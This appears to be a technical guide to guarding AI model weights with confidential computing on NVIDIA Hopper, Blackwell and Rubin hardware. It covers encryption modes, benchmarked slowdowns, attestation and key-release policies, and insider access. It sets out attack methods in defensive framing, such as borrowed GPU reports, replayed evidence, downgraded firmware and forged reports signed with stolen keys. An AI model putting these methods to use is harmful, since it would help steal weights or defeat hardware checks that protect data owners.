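In single-GPU mode, a CVM controls one whole GPU. Hopper and Blackwell both support this, and in August 2025 NVIDIA began supporting several such CVMs on one Hopper server. The weights cross only the PCIe link, where they are encrypted. The main limit is memory. An H200 has 141 GB and a B200 about 183 GB, and this memory must hold both the weights and the key-value cache, which stores working data for each conversation.

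For larger models on Hopper, NVIDIA offers a mode called protected PCIe. It gives one CVM all eight GPUs in a server and the four switch chips that connect them. Traffic between the CPU and the GPUs is encrypted, but traffic between the GPUs over NVLink is unencrypted. The CVM controls the switches, so reading the NVLink traffic should require physical access to the server.

While a model runs, NVLink mostly carries activations, the intermediate results that GPUs pass to each other. Activations reveal users' data more directly than they reveal the weights. But the weights also cross NVLink if the serving software loads them into one GPU and copies them to the others, so a deployer who uses protected PCIe should have each GPU load its own share from the CVM. Protected PCIe works only on air-cooled eight-GPU systems.

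Blackwell removes this weakness by also encrypting NVLink, for up to eight GPUs in one CVM. An insider who taps either PCIe or NVLink gets ciphertext. NVIDIA's August 2025 release supported only one Blackwell GPU per CVM, but the *Release Notes* for NVIDIA's Kubernetes software, which manages programs across many servers, now list multi-GPU support for the B200. NVIDIA says the newer B300 also supports the mode.

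The Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protected group to all the GPUs and CPUs in its rack. NVIDIA (2026) says the rack encrypts data on its high-speed links, which would prevent an insider from reading data as it moves between the chips. NVIDIA also makes the CPUs, so the owner of the weights has to trust one company for both the CPUs and the GPUs.

NVIDIA's Vera Rubin racks are shipping, but it is less clear whether customers can already use their confidential mode. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* described the quarter that ended on October 25 as the platform's first with production shipments. In May, NVIDIA named 11 cloud companies that were adopting its confidential computing but did not say which would offer it on Rubin. The release notes for Kubernetes list Hopper and Blackwell GPUs but not Rubin.

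NVIDIA also sells racks of 72 Blackwell GPUs, which are easy to confuse with this product. VentureBeat describes Rubin as the first platform to provide confidential computing across a whole rack, and NVIDIA documents Blackwell's confidential computing mode only for groups of up to eight GPUs.

### TDISP and IDE

Two standards could replace the bounce buffer. With Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), circuits at each end of the PCIe link encrypt the traffic and detect any change to it. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) determines which devices the CVM trusts. The CVM checks the GPU's identity and firmware, the GPU locks its configuration so the host cannot alter it, and the CPU then lets the GPU read and write the CVM's private memory.

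Removing the bounce buffer would mainly save time, since the weights cross the link as ciphertext either way. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports about 10 GB per second for large encrypted transfers to a B200. The driver encrypts on only about one CPU core per GPU. Extra threads did not help, and with 16 threads, transfers to the GPU slowed to 5.4 GB per second.

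Every component on the path has to support the standards. Nertney and Mandakolathur list a compatible CPU, a Blackwell GPU, and matching firmware and drivers. Any PCIe switch between the CPU and the GPU must be able to pass IDE traffic through. Intel calls its version of the technique TDX Connect and says its Xeon 6 processors support it. AMD calls its version SEV-TIO.

TDISP still lacks software support. Asad and Grunseid tested a Xeon 6 server with B200 GPUs in 2026 and wrote that the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for that combination. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) also write in *ENCLAVEX* that NVIDIA does not yet support Intel's or AMD's version of TDISP. Deployers should plan for bounce buffers and ask any supplier that advertises TDISP for a working demonstration.

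### A model split across two racks

The protected group contains only chips that have passed attestation and share keys. Its boundary is the server or, on Rubin, the rack. Any machine outside the group that computes with some of the weights needs those weights in plaintext, so its administrators can read them.

Suppose a developer splits a 120-layer model between two Vera Rubin racks, with layers 1 to 60 on rack A and layers 61 to 120 on rack B. NVIDIA links the racks with InfiniBand or Ethernet, not NVLink. For every token, rack A sends its results to rack B over this network.

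If someone starts rack B with confidential mode off, its host administrator can read layers 61 to 120 from GPU memory and make exact copies of half the weights, even though rack A is still protected. A single unprotected server that handles a few layers exposes those layers in the same way, and an unprotected spare server that holds the whole model for busy periods exposes all the weights.

If both racks are protected but the network is not, an insider can read whatever crosses it. In normal operation, this traffic consists of activations, which expose users' data and might help an attacker reconstruct parts of the model. Loading is more dangerous if rack A decrypts the whole file and forwards half of it to rack B, because the weights themselves then cross the network. Each rack should instead separately pass attestation, receive the key and load its own encrypted share.

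The CVMs also need to encrypt the data they send each other. NVIDIA's BlueField-4 network cards can encrypt traffic at up to 800 gigabits per second, which protects data on the cable. But if the host's staff manage the card, the data may reach equipment they control before it is encrypted. The developer should find out who holds the card's keys and whether attestation covers its firmware.

Confidential mode also slows links between servers on Hopper and Blackwell, because it blocks GPUDirect RDMA, which normally lets network cards read GPU memory directly. Data has to travel from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to the other server's CPU and then to that server's GPU, with the slow encrypted path at both ends. This affects operators who process prompts on one server and generate answers on another. Asad and Grunseid expect such a split to be harder under confidential mode, but they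 did not measure it. Each of the two servers normally holds a full copy of the model, so leaving one unprotected to gain speed would expose all the weights.

### Accelerators from other makers

Researchers have designed protected environments for many other chips, but few are ready to buy. *SoK*, a 2026 survey by Wang, Huang and colleagues, covers 51 designs, of which 43 work with only one type of accelerator and 12 have public source code. Many cannot resist physical attacks because they do not encrypt memory, and most lack something that reliable attestation needs. A few are industrial designs, such as Microsoft's ITX for the IPU accelerator, but the survey concludes that the technique is not yet widely used.

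AMD's Helios rack competes with the Vera Rubin NVL72. According to VentureBeat, NVIDIA builds confidential computing into every component, while AMD prioritizes open standards for connecting chips. An open connection standard does not by itself keep a host administrator out of accelerator memory. A deployer should ask any maker, including NVIDIA, which links the hardware encrypts, whether the host can read accelerator memory, and whether the chip can prove its settings to a remote party.

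### The Blackwell benchmark

Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai ran the most detailed public test of Blackwell's performance in confidential mode. They used a server with two Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight B200 GPUs, and ran each workload on it twice with the same disks, once with confidential mode and Intel's TDX protection on and once with both off. They restarted the server between runs because earlier programs could leave a GPU in a bad state. One early run without a restart showed a 16% performance loss on a workload whose actual loss is 2%.

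They tested speed, not security. They describe the weights as encrypted in GPU memory, but the evidence indicates that the B200 keeps them there as plaintext.

The table gives a selection of their results. "Patched" means that the serving software included changes for confidential mode.

| Model and conditions | GPUs | Tokens per second, mode off | Mode on | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, unpatched, 64 requests at once | 1 | 11,137 | 6,805 | 38.9% |
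| Nemotron-3-Super-120B, unpatched, 64 requests | 1 | 2,637 | 2,592 | 1.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights), patched, 32 requests, 2,048-token answers | 4 | 2,458 | 2,420 | 1.5% |
| The same | 8 | 2,586 | 2,493 | 3.6% |
| The same, 256-token answers | 8 | 1,701 | 1,456 | 14.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, patched, 32 requests, prompts of about 32,000 tokens | 8 | 195.4 | 191.8 | about 2% |

Latency followed the same pattern. With Qwen3-8B, the wait for the first token grew from 259 to 409 milliseconds, and the time for each later token grew from 5.48 to 8.28 milliseconds. With Nemotron, the wait for the first token grew from 1,421 to 1,454 milliseconds, and the time for each later token grew from 21.81 to 22.17 milliseconds.

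The GPU's arithmetic was almost as fast as usual in every test. The slowdown came from communication between the CPU and the GPU or between GPUs.

### Why small, frequent tasks suffer most

A CPU starts each piece of GPU work by sending a command, and in confidential mode that command crosses an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per command with the mode off and 15.7 with it on. The extra 12.25 microseconds do not depend on how much work the command starts. If the GPU has to wait for each command, a task of 20 microseconds takes about 60% longer, but a task of 2,000 microseconds takes 0.6% longer.

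Small data transfers have a similar fixed delay. Setting up the encryption takes 3 to 6 microseconds no matter how little data the CPU sends, and this setup time dominates for transfers of 64 kilobytes or less.

Generating text requires many small commands, because the model produces one token at a time and each token passes through every layer. In a test with a 9-billion-weight model and the serving program vLLM, each step required about 185 commands. With a fixed delay of 12.25 microseconds per command, each step should take 2.27 milliseconds longer. The measured increase was 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79, and throughput fell by a third.

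The formula sometimes underestimates the added time. In Asad and Grunseid's own synthetic test, 181 commands per step should have added 2.2 milliseconds but added 3.7. With eight GPUs in the protected group, the time per command rose to about 31 microseconds. Asad and Grunseid therefore treat 12 microseconds as a minimum.

Larger batches reduce the relative throughput loss because each command starts more work. Schambach and colleagues measured the loss on an H200 running an 8-billion-parameter model with prompts and answers of 128 tokens each. Confidential mode cut throughput by 35% to 63%, and the loss tended to shrink as the batch grew from 1 to 64 requests. These figures are a poor guide to the slowdown when serving a large model, because a small model with short prompts and unpatched software is close to the worst case.

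### The software changes that recovered the loss

The most effective setting is a CUDA graph, which records many GPU tasks so that the CPU can start them with one command. In the synthetic test, recording a whole step cut the slowdown from 141% to 4%. Serving programs often record only parts of a step, which is why vLLM still sent 185 commands.

The 39% loss on Qwen3-8B came from idle GPU time instead. Serving software normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one. In confidential mode, this copy delays the software that schedules the work, so the GPU has to wait. GPU utilisation fell from 74% to 57%, and power use also fell. Nemotron lost little because its design prevents this overlap even with confidential mode off.

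Asad and Grunseid moved the copy to a separate worker thread and stopped requesting pinned memory, which does not help in confidential mode. Because the mode disables the usual timer, they also gave the software a different clock for choosing the fastest version of each GPU program. With these patches, a 72-billion-weight model on one GPU lost at most 0.6% with 1 to 32 simultaneous requests. Across ten combinations of prompt and answer length, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%.

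This result can't be compared directly with the 39%, because fixed delays slow a larger model proportionally less than one with 8 billion weights. However, the patches also cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds in a single-GPU test, matching the speed with the mode off. The changes were not yet standard in the main serving programs, so a deployer has to check for them.

Software cannot remove the slowdown from encrypting NVLink. In one paper's test, a common operation that adds up results from several GPUs slowed from 185 to 156 GB per second, or 16%, although its table gives the loss as 10%. Small writes between GPUs took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7.

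The slowdown depends on how the developer divides the model across GPUs. Tensor parallelism splits each layer's matrices across GPUs, which must then combine their results at every layer. Dividing MiniMax over four GPUs instead of eight halved the throughput loss, keeping about 94% of the throughput. Most of the NVLink delay comes from reading the prompt, so long answers spread it over more tokens. Training combines results constantly and took 11 to 13% longer in the standard 16-bit format or with a mixture-of-experts model, and 24% longer for a dense model in an 8-bit format.

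### NVIDIA's 98% and the older estimates

NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance. Its test used B300 GPUs, patched software and the Qwen3.5-397B model. Over 14 combinations of prompt length and number of requests, the throughput loss ranged from 1.0% to 7.5% and averaged 3.9%, which leaves about 96% of normal throughput. This agrees well with the patched results from Asad and Grunseid, so a throughput loss in the low single digits is a fair expectation for a large model on well-configured Blackwell servers.

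Older estimates of 10 to 20% are too high for that case, but they are reasonable for training and for short answers from a model spread over eight GPUs. They are too low for small models on unpatched software. For traffic that would otherwise need 100 GPUs, the budget must cover 103 at a 3% loss and 164 at a 39% loss.

### Which mode to choose

The sizes in this table leave a quarter of GPU memory for the key-value cache and other working data. At one byte per weight, a billion weights take up 1 GB. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists which combinations of GPU, firmware, driver and mode the company supports, and a deployer should check it before buying.

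| Size of the weights | GPUs | Mode | Links an insider could still read | Expected loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 135 GB (105 GB on an H200) | 1 | Single GPU | None in plaintext | About 1% on a patched B200; 35% or more for small models on unpatched software |
| About 135 to 1,100 GB | 2 to 8 | Blackwell with encrypted NVLink | None in plaintext | 1.5 to 5% for long answers, about 14% for short ones, 11 to 24% for training |
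| Up to about 850 GB, with only H200s available | 8 | Protected PCIe | NVLink between the GPUs | Measure before committing |
| Over 1,100 GB | 9 to 72 | Vera Rubin NVL72, if NVIDIA confirms support for the exact system; otherwise compress the model to fit eight Blackwell GPUs | None inside the rack, according to NVIDIA | Measure before committing |
| Any model spread over several servers or racks | Several protected groups | Separate attestation and key release for each group | The network, unless the CVMs encrypt what they send | Measure before committing; direct GPU-to-network transfers do not work on Hopper or Blackwell |

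## Checking the server before releasing the key to the weights

The host administrator starts the CVM, assigns GPUs to it and sets their confidential mode. *PAL*M* (2026), a design for attesting the properties of generative models, therefore treats a new CVM and its connection to the GPU as untrusted until attestation shows otherwise. The owner of the weights can store the encrypted file on the server in advance, because the file is useless without a 32-byte key, which the server receives only if it passes attestation.

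### The steps in order

Two services outside the server take part in the check. The key service holds the key to the weights and the policy for releasing it, and the verifier checks the evidence from the chips. One organisation can run both.

Three current procedures agree on the main steps. NVIDIA describes one for clusters with its GPUs. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), NIST draft IR 8320E, describes a prototype on Microsoft's cloud that uses Intel TDX but no GPU. The third is the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released in September 2026 for weights that leave their builder's own servers. Its exchange covers the CPU and, where the builder requires it, the GPU, according to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*.

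With a GPU included, the full procedure runs as follows:

1. The CVM asks for the weight key. The key service replies with a challenge, a large random number that it uses only once.
2. A program in the CVM creates a new pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key, which stays in the CVM's memory, can decrypt it.
3. The program sends the challenge to the GPU, which returns a signed report containing it.
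4. The program requests a signed report from the CPU. This report has a 64-byte field that the CVM can fill, and the program uses it for a hash of the challenge and the public key.
5. The CVM sends both reports to the key service, which passes them to the verifier. The verifier checks the signatures and certificate chains, asks the chip makers whether they have revoked any certificate, and compares firmware versions and measurements with approved values. It may delegate part of this work to online services run by NVIDIA and Intel.
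6. The key service applies its release policy to the results. If every condition holds, it encrypts the weight key with the CVM's public key and sends it.
7. The CVM decrypts the weight key and uses it to decrypt the weights.

The CPU's signature has to cover the public key because the host administrator controls the network connection. If the CVM sent its public key separately, the administrator could replace it with their own, and the key service would encrypt the weight key for the administrator.

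The NIST prototype adds a layer to step 6. Its key service creates a temporary AES key, encrypts the weight key with it, and encrypts the temporary key with the CVM's public key. The system that stores the weight key also has its own release policy, so an insider who loosens one policy still has to get past the other.

In this prototype, the CVM itself sends its evidence to Intel's verification service, receives a signed token and presents it to the key service. A copied token is of little use without the private key in the CVM, but a token can become out of date. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common token format for CPUs and GPUs. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document for internet standards, written by Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA staff. Its sample token is valid for eight hours, and the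 challenge is an optional field. A key service should require a token that contains its own recent challenge.

### The GPU's report

NVIDIA burns a unique Device Identity Key into every GPU during manufacturing. According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU combines its built-in secret with measurements of its firmware at start-up to derive a second key, the Attestation Key, and signs its reports with that instead of the Device Identity Key. Different firmware therefore produces a different Attestation Key.

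A chain of five certificates connects the Attestation Key to NVIDIA. The first is for the Attestation Key and is signed by the Device Identity Key. The next three are for the device, NVIDIA's provisioning authority and the GPU model, and the last is NVIDIA's root certificate. The GPU supplies two of the five and the driver supplies the rest. A tampered driver could supply a false root certificate, so the verifier uses its own stored copy of NVIDIA's. It then checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked.

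The report contains 64 measurement records, each for one component, such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings. A separate block gives the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the card. The verifier uses these versions to download two reference files from NVIDIA, checks NVIDIA's signature on them, and compares the records with the values the files allow.

This comparison detects modified firmware but not old firmware. The verifier fetches the reference file for whatever version the GPU reports, so a genuine version from two years ago can still match. A host administrator could therefore install old firmware with a known flaw and pass the check, unless NVIDIA has withdrawn that version's reference file or the GPU rejects the older version. To prevent this, the release policy also needs to set a minimum firmware version.

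False alarms also occur. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* warns that GPU attestation may fail because measurement record 9 doesn't match, and gives a workaround that starts with fully stopping the machine. Operators under pressure may prefer to exclude the record from the comparison, but they would then miss a real change to the component it covers.

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists everything its verifier can report about a GPU, including the GPU's model, versions, certificates and debug status. The list doesn't cover the operating system or the programs in the CVM, so a GPU can pass every check while the software that controls it copies the weights to the internet.

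### The CPU's report

The CPU's report fills this gap because it includes measurements of the software that the CVM starts. Intel TDX stores these measurements in five 48-byte registers. The table follows the mapping in *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025).

| What the CVM loads | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual firmware | MRTD | Launch digest |
| Firmware data and settings | RTMR 0 | No separate register |
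| Kernel, initial disk image and start-up options | RTMR 1 | No separate register |
| Operating system programs | RTMR 2 | No separate register |
| Reserved | RTMR 3 | No separate register |

The CPU fixes MRTD when the CVM starts. Software can update the four RTMRs later, but only by adding to them:

new value = SHA-384(old value ‖ hash of the component)

The symbol ‖ means that the two values are joined end to end. The final value depends on every recorded component and the order in which they loaded. Malicious code that loads late can add another entry, but it cannot restore the value the register would have had if that code had never loaded.

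AMD's attestation report covers only the launch. To extend that coverage to the model-serving program, the deployer has to build an image in which the measured start-up code checks everything it loads.

On Intel machines, the CPU's TDX module produces the report, and the host passes it to the Quoting Enclave, a small protected program written by Intel. The enclave checks the report and signs it with a key that Intel's certificates authenticate. The host administrator can block this exchange but cannot change the report without detection.

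Some clouds also run a paravisor, a layer of software between the CVM's operating system and the hypervisor, inside the protected boundary. The cloud company normally supplies it. The CPU report can include a measurement of the paravisor, but a customer needs the source code to learn what the software does. Rezabek and colleagues note that Microsoft's paravisor for Azure was closed-source until the company introduced an open-source version, OpenHCL. With a closed-source paravisor, the owner of the weights also has to trust the cloud company's developers.

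### A sample release policy

Suppose a developer serves a model from one Intel TDX server with eight B200 GPUs. Its release policy could look like this:

| Field | Required value | What an insider gains if the policy omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge | Both reports contain the number issued for this request | A host administrator can resend good reports recorded before tampering with the server |
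| Public key | The CPU report covers it | A host administrator can substitute another key and receive the weight key |
| Certificates | Valid up to the stored root certificates, with none revoked or on hold | Someone who has extracted a chip's signing key can keep using it after the maker revokes it |
| CPU firmware | Status "UpToDate" | A host administrator can withhold a security update and use the published flaw |
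| GPU driver and firmware | At least the listed versions, and all measurements match | A host administrator can install an older signed version with a known flaw |
| CVM debug mode | Off | The host can read the CVM's private memory, including the weight key |
| GPU debug and developer-tools mode | Off | An observer on the host may infer what the model is doing from performance counters |
| Image hash | On the approved list | Anyone who can start a CVM can run a program that requests the weight key and prints it |
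| GPU model and number | Eight different B200s, each with its own valid report | A host administrator can add an unprotected GPU and read the share of the weights it receives |

A key service needs to check these fields even when the verifier's overall verdict is favorable. In the sample token from Kostal and colleagues, the verdict on the CPU is "affirming", but the token also lists the firmware status as "OutOfDate" and includes two Intel security advisories. The verdict on the GPU is also "affirming", although the verifier had no reference values for the GPU's fuses or for one group of its firmware. The token is only an illustration, but a key service that checked only the verdict would release the key to that machine.

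The sample policy in the NIST draft has a similar problem. Bartock and colleagues write that their policy requires current firmware, but the printed version sets "enforce_tcb_upto_date" to "false". Its only other condition is that the machine uses Intel TDX. Because it contains no image hash, a host administrator could satisfy it with a genuine CVM running hostile software. The draft presents its prototype as one possible approach, and its main text mentions policies that require approved software, but deployers should still write their own policy instead of copying the sample. They should also remove the prototype's other shortcuts, such as storing passwords in an unencrypted file and skipping the check of the key service's certificate.

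TDX debug mode exposes a CVM's CPU state and all its private memory to the hypervisor, which removes the protection completely. The GPU's developer-tools mode is much less risky because the performance counters it leaves on give the host only indirect clues. NVIDIA's list of GPU claims has no field named after this mode. The closest is "dbgstat", which shows whether debug facilities are enabled. NVIDIA says attestation fails in developer-tools mode, so the policy should require both a successful measurement comparison and a "dbgstat" value of "disabled".

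NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* gives an example image with remote login disabled, no root shell and driver version 580 or later. The deployer must register the image's hash as an approved value before any production key release. This hash is the most important field against a host administrator, because the other checks only establish that the hardware is genuine and properly configured. However, it protects less than any other field against whoever approves the hashes.

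The policy should also name the exact GPU model, because NVIDIA's architecture check accepts Ampere as well as Hopper, and Ampere lacks much of the later protection. The documentation for this check does not mention Blackwell, although Intel (2026) lists the B200 as supported by its combined CPU and GPU attestation. A deployer with B200s should find out what its verifier returns for them.

The policy should also compare the GPUs' unique identifiers, because one genuine GPU could produce all eight reports and pass a check that only counts them. On Hopper servers in protected PCIe mode, the policy should cover the four switch chips too. Each GPU's claims can list the switches it connects to, and NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims* describes a matching list of GPUs for each switch, so the verifier can compare the two. Both lists are optional, so the policy has to treat a missing list as a failure.

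### Testing that the check can fail

Help Net Security points out that passing OPAQUE's public tests for the Weight Custody Manifest confirms the logic of the code, and that confirming the hardware takes a separate test on the machine the builder plans to use. The suite's 91 checks, in four levels, all use synthetic evidence and synthetic root certificates, and they skip the cryptographic verification of the GPU. The quick-start demonstration runs the key service and the protected workload in a single ordinary program, with a placeholder key.

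OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. It also says two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files, which helps outsiders check that the published code matches the program. Neither result covers another deployer's server or policy.

A deployer can test its own system with a dummy key in place of the weight key. A normal request should succeed. The deployer should then break one condition at a time, for example by changing one byte of the image, switching on developer-tools mode, installing old firmware, removing a GPU or resending yesterday's reports. Each of these requests should fail. These failure tests are needed because a policy that accepts everything would also pass the normal test.

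### Borrowed GPU reports

A GPU's report proves that a genuine GPU in confidential mode answered the challenge, but it does not identify the CVM that uses the GPU. The news article *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* describes how an attacker can "borrow" a valid report from one GPU and present it on behalf of another.

Suppose an attacker has two H100s. GPU A has confidential mode off, so the attacker can read its memory. GPU B is properly protected. When the key service sends a challenge, the attacker's software forwards it to GPU B, which signs a correct report. The software returns that report to the key service, obtains the weight key and loads the weights into GPU A. A fresh challenge does not prevent this attack, because GPU B answers it in real time.

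The attacker must control the software that presents the report. If the CVM runs an approved image, a host administrator has a harder task, because NVIDIA's driver in the CVM opens its encrypted session only with a genuine GPU. If the administrator forwards the whole session to a genuine GPU elsewhere, the weights arrive encrypted and the administrator still cannot read them.

If the policy has no image hash, the attacker can replace the driver. A guest administrator can also replace it after the CVM has started.

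The host's staff can also legitimately obtain GPU reports through the management connection to check the state of their equipment. Kostal and colleagues include a field for each report's purpose so that a key service can reject reports produced for maintenance.

### Putting the GPU's report inside the CPU's

The usual remedy is to have the CPU sign the GPU's report along with its own. In *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs*, Patidar, Bindra and colleagues (2026) use this method on a commercial network where anonymous owners rent out their servers. A program in the CVM collects the GPU report and places it in the field of the CPU report that the CVM can fill.

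Since the field holds only 64 bytes, the CVM has to store a hash there and send the full GPU reports separately. For eight GPUs, the value could be

R = SHA-512(n ‖ K ‖ G₁ ‖ … ‖ G₈)

where n is the challenge, K is the CVM's public key and G₁ to G₈ are the GPU reports. SHA-512 produces exactly 64 bytes. The key service computes R from the data it receives and compares it with the value in the CPU's report. If anyone has exchanged a single GPU report or the public key on the way, the values differ.

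This ties the reports to one CVM, but it does not prove that the GPUs are attached to that CVM, because the CPU signs whatever 64 bytes the guest software supplies. The guest software must therefore take the reports from the GPUs it uses, confirm that the same GPUs are at the other end of its encrypted sessions, and refuse to load weights into any others. An approved image can do all this if its builders wrote it correctly, so the link between the GPU evidence and the actual GPUs depends on the image hash.

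*PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger link, between two protected programs using Intel's older SGX technology. Programs on the same machine can derive the same secret key from the CPU, so one can detect evidence relayed from another machine. An Intel or AMD processor and an NVIDIA GPU don't share such a secret from the factory.

The remedy also depends on the CPU's signing key staying secret. An attacker who has stolen one does not need a CVM, because they can write a report with the approved image hash and their own public key, add the hash of borrowed GPU reports, and sign the result. Every check in the sample policy then passes until the maker revokes the certificate. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the TEE.fail researchers extracted such keys and used them to defeat NVIDIA's protection. Patidar and colleagues exclude forged signatures from the attacks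 they consider, and the Weight Custody Manifest cannot distinguish an authorised signing key from a stolen one.

The token in Kostal and colleagues' draft has a field that indicates whether the verifier considers all the components bound together. The field can be "true", "false" or "unknown", and a verifier may omit it. A key service should accept only "true", and its operator should know how the verifier reaches that result. The draft also assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data over NVLink, but GPUs running a model together do so constantly. For such a model, the key service needs additional checks on the links and switches.

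### Flaws in approved software

A matching image hash shows that the CVM started the approved software, but not that the software is free of flaws. If the model-serving program has a bug that lets a user's request read arbitrary memory, the hash still matches after an attacker discovers the bug. NVIDIA lists application vulnerabilities among the risks its design does not cover. Revoking approval of the image stops new key releases, but a CVM that already holds the weights keeps them until it shuts down.

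### Changes after launch

Attestation describes the server at the moment the chips produce the evidence. Kostal and colleagues assume that the CVM's hardware stays the same afterwards and require the system to block changes such as adding a GPU. Any change needs a full new attestation.

Patidar and colleagues repeat attestation about every 72 minutes and stop sending work to a server that fails. This limits how long a server with a revoked certificate or a missing GPU stays in use, but a thief with a connection of 10 gigabits per second could copy 5.4 terabytes between checks, which is more than the size of many large models.

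Repeated checks also miss many break-ins, so a CVM can keep passing them while an intruder copies its weights. The TDX registers change only when software records a new component, and an attacker who takes over a running program in memory has no reason to record anything. AMD's launch digest never changes after the CVM starts.

The order of the checks also matters. On Patidar and colleagues' network, the CVM receives its disk key after a check of the CPU's measurements early in start-up, before the GPU is checked. This order suits a network that sends customers' work only to servers that have passed both checks. A developer who stores weights on that disk should encrypt them with a second key and release that key only after the GPU check.

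### Where the server is

Neither the CPU's report nor the GPU's shows where the machine is. CPU makers don't promise protection against some physical attacks and leave it to the data centre to prevent them. An operator who claims to use a guarded data centre could run the same CPU and GPU in a private workshop, and the reports would look the same.

*Proof of Cloud* adds evidence from the cloud company using a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that records the software a server starts and signs the record. The cloud company issues the TPM's certificate, so a valid signature links the server to that company. On an ordinary rented CVM, the TPM is virtual, and the verifier compares the TPM's start-up record with the registers in the CPU's report.

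A customer who rents a whole server controls the host software and could forward TPM requests to a genuine cloud machine while running the CVM elsewhere. Rezabek and colleagues call this a "mix-and-match" attack. Their defense has the physical TPM lock the virtual TPM's signing key to the exact host software that started, and has the CVM include the matching public key in its CPU report. They built a prototype on Intel servers in Google's cloud. The method does not yet work on AMD, which lacks the additional registers it needs.

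The proof depends on the assumption that the cloud company and its technicians will not tamper with the hardware. The reasoning is that the company's reputation is worth more than the data. A customer who suspects that a reseller's server is not really in the cloud can use the proof to check, but it gives no protection against a technician inside the cloud company's data centre.

Other location checks are weaker. Patidar and colleagues tie each CVM to the network address from which it first passed attestation. This makes the CVM harder to copy to another site, but an operator can route traffic from elsewhere through the same address. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes recognising individual GPUs by small differences in their memory timing and combining this with a network location check. The method is intended for consumer cards without confidential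 computing.

A developer with its own servers can use a simpler check, recording the identifiers of its CPUs and GPUs at installation and releasing the key only to chips whose reports contain a listed identifier. This excludes borrowed GPUs from outside the company and CVMs on unknown machines. The developer cannot tell from this check whether someone has moved a listed server to another room, so it still needs locks, cameras and an equipment inventory.

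## Administrators with access inside the confidential virtual machine

A server can have two root accounts, one on the host and one in the CVM, each with unrestricted rights in its own operating system. The hardware protects the weights from root on the host but not from root in the CVM, even after the server passes every attestation check and receives the key to the weights.

### Two root accounts on one server

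Suppose both administrators try to read the memory of the program that serves the model. The host administrator tells the hypervisor to save the CVM's memory to a file and gets ciphertext at most, because the CPU decrypts those pages only for code running in the CVM. The guest administrator attaches a debugger to the program and reads plaintext, because the debugger runs in the CVM.

The CPU uses one memory key for the whole virtual machine and does not distinguish between the machine's users. The guest's operating system decides which program may read which memory, and root controls the operating system.

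Moving the weights to the GPU does not protect them from a guest administrator, who can take control of the serving program and have it copy the weights back from HBM. The weights cross the PCIe bus encrypted, but the driver in the CVM decrypts them on arrival.

The CVM also configures the GPU, so Gu and colleagues say that compromising the CVM undermines the GPU's protection. They add that in published attacks on NVIDIA GPUs, such as spying through the GPU's caches or injecting code, the attacker typically starts with direct access to the victim's GPU. A guest administrator already has that access.

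| Action | Root on the host | Root in the guest |
|---|---|---|
| Read the serving program's CPU memory | Ciphertext at most | Plaintext |
| Read the weight key while the model loads | No | Yes |
| Read the GPU session keys | No | Yes |
| Copy the weights out of GPU memory | The firewall blocks it | Yes, through the driver |
| Send data out of the building | Yes, but has only ciphertext | Yes, as far as the network outside the CVM allows |

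Vendors' descriptions can hide the difference between administrators outside a confidential virtual machine (CVM) and those with root inside it. Red Hat, which sells the Kubernetes platform OpenShift, writes that a CVM shuts out anyone who is not the workload's "rightful owner". It is referring to malicious infrastructure or cluster administrators, so the claim does not cover an employee of the owner who has root in the CVM.

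NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* for virtual machines places every party outside the environment where the model runs, which is true only if the guest image gives none of them a way in. NVIDIA excludes malicious guest images, vulnerable serving code and an application's own logging from what confidential computing covers. NVIDIA also promises protection from debugging and administrative tools, but this can only mean tools on the host, since the same tools work normally inside the confidential virtual machine.

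Other hardware could also exclude the guest administrator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an accelerator that obtains the weight key itself, so software on the CPU only forwards ciphertext. Thiergart and colleagues want similar independence from the CPU for SL5 and write that Blackwell still relies on the CPU's protected environment to isolate memory and verify code. They point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that does not require trusting the CPU.

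Even with such a chip, someone allowed to submit work could combine several permitted operations into one that copies the weights out. Thiergart and colleagues suggest running only large GPU programs that have been verified not to leak data, alone or in combination. On Hopper and Blackwell, deployers have to use software to keep administrators out of the confidential virtual machine.

### How an insider gets into the guest

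Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide the risks into systemic and introduced ones. Systemic risks come with the parts the deployer buys, such as a flaw in the CPU, and the main remedy is to install patches quickly. Introduced risks come from how the deployer designs and configures the system. Most routes into the guest are introduced risks, so the deployer can close them without waiting for a chip maker.

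The simplest way in is a remote login such as SSH, which opens a shell, a program that runs typed commands. Standard server images include remote login because staff use it for repairs. Anyone who steals an administrator's login key gets the same shell.

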